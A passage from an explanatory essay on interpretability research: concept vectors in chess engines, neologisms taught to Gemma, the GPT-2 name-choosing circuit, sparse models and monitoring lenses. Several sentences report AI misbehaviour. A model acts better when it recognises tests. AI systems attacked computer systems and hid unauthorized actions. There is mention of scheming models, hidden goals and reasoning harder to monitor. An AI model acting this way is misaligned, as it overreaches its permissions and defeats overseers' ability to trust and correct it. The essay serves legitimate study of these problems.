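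Schut and colleagues studied only standard chess, so they didn't run the harder test of whether AlphaZero's concepts still apply when familiar patterns are missing. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) studies another network, a transformer that plays standard chess at grandmaster level. The transformer's strength falls towards that of an amateur in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start.

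### The case for new words

The grandmasters learned from examples, but communicating every machine concept that way would be slow. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines need new shared words, or neologisms. Their premise is that a machine's concepts differ from ours even where they seem to match. Researchers who call a neuron a "sentiment" neuron may assume it tracks exactly what people mean by sentiment, while a new word would remind them to check.

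They also think words give a useful level of detail. A full list of a network's calculations is too long to help anyone, and a test score contains too little information. People can also combine words, so naming one concept helps them express many others.

To test this, the researchers added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma, a language model from Google. They trained only the vector that represents the word, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so the model works exactly as before unless someone uses the word.

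In the first experiment, which requested answers of several hundred words, the standard model never reached the requested length. Many more answers reached it when the new word replaced "ensure" in the request.

In the second experiment, the new word meant that the model should give a different answer from the previous ones. The researchers tested it by having the model guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the number within ten tries 69% of the time. The standard model mostly guessed 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20% chance of finding the number even in 100 tries. With the new word, its guesses varied much more and its chances improved greatly.

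These experiments taught human concepts to a machine. A third experiment aimed to teach a machine's concept to humans, using a word trained on the answers that Gemma rated best and worst. Asking for answers that were extremely "good" in this sense raised Gemma's average rating of them to 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for answers that were extremely "not good". In one of the "not good" answers, the model refused to give a tiramisu recipe on safety grounds. This suggested that Gemma rates refusals poorly, and the researchers confirmed this from its ratings.

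### Asking the model what a new word means

In a follow-up, some of the same researchers tested whether a model can explain a word it has learned this way. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught Gemma words for seven simple properties of an answer. They asked Gemma for synonyms of each word and gave it a questionnaire about the word, and a second model turned its answers into a description. To test these explanations, they replaced the new word in the prompt with the synonym or description.

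The table shows how much of the difference between Gemma's normal answers and the training examples each method reproduced. A figure above 100% means the effect was stronger than in the examples.

| Property of the answer | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence long | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Often uses "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
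| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Some synonyms made little sense to people. In an early trial, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant a one-sentence answer. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request also shortened answers from Gemini, another Google model, which had never been trained on the new word. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it worked on both models but a person would not expect it to.

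New words also worked in combination. One stood for answers to which Gemini gives a higher probability than to a reference answer, a property that is hard for people to recognize. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word and 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt instead. Examples worked better than a new word for making answers short.

### Whether new words explain anything

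A new word may let people refer to a concept without knowing what it is. The word's vector is learned from examples, much as AlphaZero's concept vectors are learned from pairs of move sequences, and neither kind of vector describes how the network computes anything. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that people can name a concept without understanding it.

A description can also work in a prompt without explaining what a word means. The description of the word for wrong answers included instructions to be unhelpful, use random words and make spelling mistakes. Following those instructions does lead Gemma to give wrong answers, but a person who read them might not guess that the word just meant "wrong".

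Another objection is that existing words may be enough if people combine them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that long descriptions get in the way, and that talking about houses would be tedious without the word "house". This is a good argument for short names, but it implies that people could describe the concept first. Descriptions also worked nearly as well as new words on average, which suggests that existing words may be enough. However, the researchers chose those seven properties themselves and already had words for them, so the experiment provides little evidence about concepts that only a machine has.

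In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) judge an explanation of a chess move by whether its ideas also apply to new positions. Language models did poorly when simply asked to explain moves, often describing superficial features of the board. The researchers then had the models look for properties that appear after one move but not after the alternative. This nearly tripled the average score, and the same method found useful concepts in Go, draughts and shogi.

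The method resembles Schut and colleagues' comparison of better and worse lines, but it produces descriptions in words instead of vectors. It doesn't look inside the engine that chose the move, so its explanation of why the move is good may differ from what the engine represents. Researchers could connect the two approaches by checking whether positions that fit a verbal description also score highly on one of AlphaZero's concept vectors.

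## How much of a language model has been reverse engineered

A concept vector from AlphaZero identifies something the network represents, but not the steps that produce or use it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt to trace all the steps of a language model's behavior, and it covers one kind of sentence. It studies how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, predicts "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

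### How GPT-2 finds the name that occurs once

Wang and colleagues made test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. For each sentence, they measured the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. The average difference over 100,000 sentences was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences, but its average probability was only 49% because the model also gave probability to other words. This probably explains why *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports only 79.7% accuracy for the same model on that paper's own prompts.

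The researchers traced the responsible heads backward from the logits using path patching, a more selective form of activation patching. They ran the model on a version of the sentence with three unrelated names, saved one head's activation, and inserted it into the original run along only certain paths, such as those that reach the logits without passing through another head. If this shrinks the gap between the two names' logits, the head's original activation favored the right answer through those paths. Ordinary activation patching can't distinguish a head that affects the logits directly from one that acts only through other heads.

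The main steps run in this order:

1. **Previous-token heads** copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went".
2. **Duplicate-token heads and induction heads** work at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", and induction heads attend to "went", where they find the information from step 1. Both groups record that the name has occurred before, and where.
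3. **S-inhibition heads** (S stands for the subject, John) work at the final word, "to". They attend to the second "John", pick up this record, and use it to steer the next group's attention away from both occurrences of "John".
4. **Name-mover heads** also work at "to". They copy whichever earlier name they attend to, which is now mostly "Mary".

The three name-mover heads gave an average of 59% of their attention to the right name. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues multiplied the vectors of many names by each head's weights. The original name was among the top five resulting tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads instead lower the score of the name they attend to. The researchers guess that this keeps the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

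Duplicate-token and induction heads mostly pass on information about position, something like "the name in fourth place occurs again", and very little about which name it is. Patching in their outputs from sentences with altered position information reduced the gap between the names by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Patching in outputs from sentences with different names in the same places had less than 8% of that effect.

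A person would probably answer "Mary" because John is giving the drink, and people rarely give things to themselves. The circuit relies only on which name occurs twice, so Wang and colleagues tested the model on passages where both names occur twice, such as "John and Mary went to the store. Mary had a good day," followed by John giving someone a bottle of milk. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length didn't cause the errors.

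Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found this weakness by trial and error. But the explanation "It said Mary because John is the giver" would have given no one a reason to look for it.

### Three tests of the circuit

The complete circuit has 26 heads and makes up 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a position in the sentence. Wang and colleagues tested it in three ways, each time measuring the difference between the two names' logits.

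| Test | What the circuit must do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Perform about as well alone as the whole model | A gap of 3.10 instead of 3.56, or 87% |
| Completeness | Still match the model when both lose the same heads | Close matches for random sets and whole groups, but differences of up to 3.09 for sets found by a targeted search |
| Minimality | Contain no head that never matters | Each head changed the gap by at least 1% of its original size once certain other heads were gone |

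The completeness test is meant to catch duplicate mechanisms that an explanation leaves out. Suppose a model has two separate mechanisms for a task, and either is enough. An explanation that lists only one passes the faithfulness test. But when the researcher removes that mechanism from both the explanation and the model, the explanation has nothing left, while the model can still do the task using the other mechanism.

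Similarly, when Wang and colleagues removed all three name-mover heads from GPT-2, the gap shrank by only 5%, because other heads took over their function. The circuit includes eight of these backup heads. Before the removal, four already behaved much like name movers, while the others did other things, such as copying both names equally. The researchers suspect that the backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors networks with redundant parts.

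The targeted search nevertheless found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the model very differently. These sets mixed heads from several groups in ways the researchers could not explain, so the account is still incomplete.

A worse explanation can also easily get a high faithfulness score. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the model's gap, while the full circuit was off by 0.46. But the smaller circuit did clearly worse on completeness when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole groups of them.

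The 87% figure also does not measure how much of the model's computation anyone understands. The researchers left all the MLP layers in place, and the model could no longer do the task when they removed every MLP layer after the first. They also did not work out why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. In a preliminary look at the larger GPT-2 medium, some of the heads that write the answer attended to neither name.

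### How ablation changes the score

To run the circuit alone, researchers have to replace the activations of everything else, and the result can depend on the replacement values they choose. For example, the counting network from the first section outputs a − 2b, and someone might propose that neuron a alone is the circuit. Setting b to zero gives the right output for three of the four switch settings, with an average squared error of 1. Setting b to its average, 0.25, gives outputs of −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, none of which is exactly right, but the average squared error falls to 0.75. Neuron a therefore looks like a better circuit under zero ablation if researchers count correct outputs, but under mean ablation if they measure squared error.

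Wang and colleagues found that replacing a head's output with zeros was unreliable, since later parts of a model may depend on the head's usual output, so they used averages instead. They took the averages from sentences with three different names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". These averages show that a name belongs in a certain place but don't show that a name occurs twice. If they had averaged over the original sentences, which all repeat a name, the replaced heads would still have indicated the repetition, and a circuit without any duplicate-token heads might have seemed to work.

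Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that seemingly minor changes to the ablation could change faithfulness scores substantially. They conclude that a score depends on the researchers' method as well as on the circuit, because the ablation determines which task the circuit has to perform. A figure such as 87% therefore means little without a description of the ablation, and two circuits' scores are comparable only if they were measured in the same way.

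### Models with few connections

The GPT-2 circuit took a lot of work, partly because almost every part of an ordinary transformer connects to every other. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained new models to be easier to take apart. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes it hard for the model to spread a concept over many neurons.

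The models learned to predict Python code, in which a piece of text that begins with a single quotation mark must end with a single one, and likewise for double ones. The circuit that chooses the closing mark uses two neurons in the first layer and one attention head in a later layer:

| Token | Neuron for any quotation mark | Neuron for the type of mark |
|---|---|---|
| Single quotation mark | Positive | Negative |
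| Double quotation mark | Positive | Positive |

At the end of the text, the attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quotation mark and copies the second neuron's value from there. A positive value raises the logit of the double quotation mark, and a negative value raises the logit of the single one. In the attention formula from the first section, the first neuron determines the shares A, and the second supplies the information that W copies. A programmer might well use the same method. The explanation covers every step from the input token to the logits.

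Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list, estimating the depth of nesting by averaging over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes, and it did. As with the repeated names in GPT-2, researchers could use their knowledge of the algorithm to choose which unusual inputs to try.

To compare sparse and ordinary models, the researchers removed as much of each model as they could while it still did a task well. Averaged over their tasks, the remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in ordinary models that predict text equally well. When they instead removed only the circuit, performance dropped sharply, so the rest of the model did not contain a complete backup of it.

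*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people can explain a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers, but not in Pythia-70m, an ordinary model used for comparison. According to the paper, however, a weight whose role is clear on one kind of text may contribute to other circuits on other text.

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of similar ability. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is fewer than GPT-2 small has.

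Training a sparse replacement for a leading model is therefore not feasible for now. As a possible workaround, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with linear maps called bridges that translate activations in both directions. A run can switch between sparse and ordinary layers and still predict text well. This could let researchers study a behavior in the sparse model and test their findings in the ordinary one. The results so far are preliminary, and the sparse model, like any substitute, could still compute something differently from the ordinary model.

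### Google DeepMind gives up on the full account

The researchers best placed to judge these efforts disagree on whether to continue them. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering. Eight people wrote the post, including Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, Bilal Chughtai, who led the first study of permutations, and Arthur Conmy, who helped find the GPT-2 circuit.

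They were disappointed by the field's progress, including their own, and list several obstacles. Sparse autoencoders still leave a reconstruction error that shows no sign of disappearing. When researchers remove part of a model, other parts compensate, as GPT-2's backup heads do, which makes causal tests hard to interpret. Current models also write long chains of reasoning and use tools over many turns, so a single pass through the network is only a small part of what needs explaining.

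The other reason is that partial understanding has already been useful. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behavior was 0%, but the model had become good at recognizing tests. Researchers found a direction in its activations associated with that recognition, without needing to know how the model recognizes a test. When they subtracted the direction, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. They got the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

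The team now wants researchers to check their progress on "proxy tasks", measurable problems that stand in for a larger goal. It regrets spending much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders on measures such as reconstruction error without knowing how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would make possible.

The post accepts that full reverse engineering might work with more time and money, and doesn't call it useless. Introducing an interview with Nanda, Wiblin puts Nanda's view more bluntly, saying that the most ambitious vision of the field is probably dead.

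### The defense of the ambitious aim

Leo Gao, who led the work on sparse models, replied the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao argues that the field has made steady progress towards simpler, more faithful circuits, and that researchers can measure this progress directly. Understanding the mechanism helps most when behavior isn't enough to tell models apart, for example when a scheming model and an honest one would give the same answers. Gao compares understanding the mechanism to debugging a program with a proper debugger instead of printing out a few values.

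The two networks for switches illustrate Gao's point on a small scale, because inspecting their internals distinguished them when four ordinary inputs could not. But the comparison with a debugger assumes that researchers can get a readable account of the model they are worried about. The DeepMind post had already raised this problem, reporting progress on models designed to be interpretable but no sign that the techniques will become efficient enough for the most capable models. The need for 100 to 1,000 times as much compute supports that view, unless bridges or similar methods succeed.

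One commenter on the DeepMind post objects to planning research by its likely impact, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories and would have done worse had they considered only work likely to be useful within ten years. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. Both could be right, since they disagree partly about how many people should do each kind of research.

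*The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes the more practical objection that if researchers have to beat simple methods that never look inside the model, the work that survives will be whatever scored well, which may not be what produced understanding. The DeepMind post has a partial answer, which is that a proxy task can itself test understanding. In one experiment, a team trained a hidden goal into a model and other researchers tried to discover it. Predicting the effect of an intervention is another such test. The post accepts that any of these tasks can mislead. For example, a lie detector that only works when a model writes "I should lie now" would do well on an easy test but miss real deception.

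Some researchers have since become more hopeful. Cammarata, for example, argues from studies of individual neurons that the prospects for understanding whole networks may be far better than he had feared.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team also used to aim to decompose models completely and describe how the parts interact. Lindsey (*Interpretability team priorities update*, December 3, 2026) says the team now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team also studies how models think at other levels of description.

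Methods for monitoring activations are becoming more urgent because reading a model's text may now catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions, and the team also has to investigate these incidents. Finding out why they happened often requires knowing what the model was representing when it acted.

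DeepMind's post focuses on the failures of the ambitious program, while Lindsey mainly cites new and pressing uses for the tools. Two of the teams that had done most to pursue a complete account now expect more from partial ones, though their reasons don't show that a complete account is impossible.

### Reading concepts with the Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in 2026. It gives a partial account of a language model by reading out concepts the model represents in its intermediate layers, including ones that never appear in its text.

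Shone and Dunlap applied the lens to what single neurons write, but it can also read h, the whole vector in the residual stream at some layer and position. If f is the vector that the final layer later produces, the Jacobian ∂f/∂h is the table of rates at which f changes with h, and the lens averages it over many texts and positions:

J = average of ∂f/∂h, readout = U J h,

where U is the matrix that turns final vectors into logits. The highest-scoring tokens suggest which concepts h contains. For the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a good readout at a middle layer would include "Texas". It would not identify the parts that produced "Texas" or the steps that lead from there to "Austin".

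Averaging can hide even simple algorithms. Suppose the two switches can take any value from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. In the difference network, raising x₁ raises the output when x₁ is the larger of the two and lowers it at the same rate when x₁ is the smaller, so the average effect is zero. In the counting network, raising x₁ raises the output when x₁ + x₂ is below 1 and lowers it when the sum is above 1, so the average effect is also zero. A lens on the inputs would make both switches look irrelevant in both networks, so we could not use it to tell the networks apart.

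Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version called the J++ lens. The original gives every position equal weight, although some produce very noisy rates. The new version sorts the activations into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each, and combines them using learned weights, which mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. In their tests, it more reliably revealed the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning. They present this as an early, informal result.

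The improved lens is still one matrix per layer, so in the example with switches it would have to assign x₁ a single direction of effect and would be wrong for half the inputs. This limitation matters less for monitoring, because detecting whether a model's activations represent the idea of deceiving its user requires a readout that is usually right but not an understanding of the algorithm.

### A behavior, a component or a whole model

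Claims to have explained a language model can mean very different things. Wang and colleagues explained how GPT-2 small chooses between two names in sentences from 15 templates. Researchers have explained behaviors this narrow several times, with accounts that pass causal tests and predict new mistakes. These accounts have known gaps. For example, when a second name occurred twice, the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small also attended to its second occurrence, which the original analysis did not cover. Accounts of ordinary models are also less complete than the best ones of sparse models.

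Explaining a component means saying what it does wherever it is active. This is harder to establish, because a component can do one thing in the sentences researchers studied and another elsewhere. For example, induction heads were already known for continuing repeated patterns, but in the GPT-2 circuit they mark where a name first occurred. The 2026 neuron studies produced descriptions that predict many neurons' activity in ordinary text. For most components, nobody knows how accurate such descriptions are on the unusual inputs that testingthewaters proposes.

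A whole-model explanation would cover every component and show how the components combine on any input. Nobody has one for any language model, even GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. Among the networks described here, the small transformer that adds modulo 113 is the closest to being fully explained, but it performs one task on 12,769 possible inputs. Explaining behaviors one at a time won't produce a whole-model explanation, because there is no complete list of what a language model can do.
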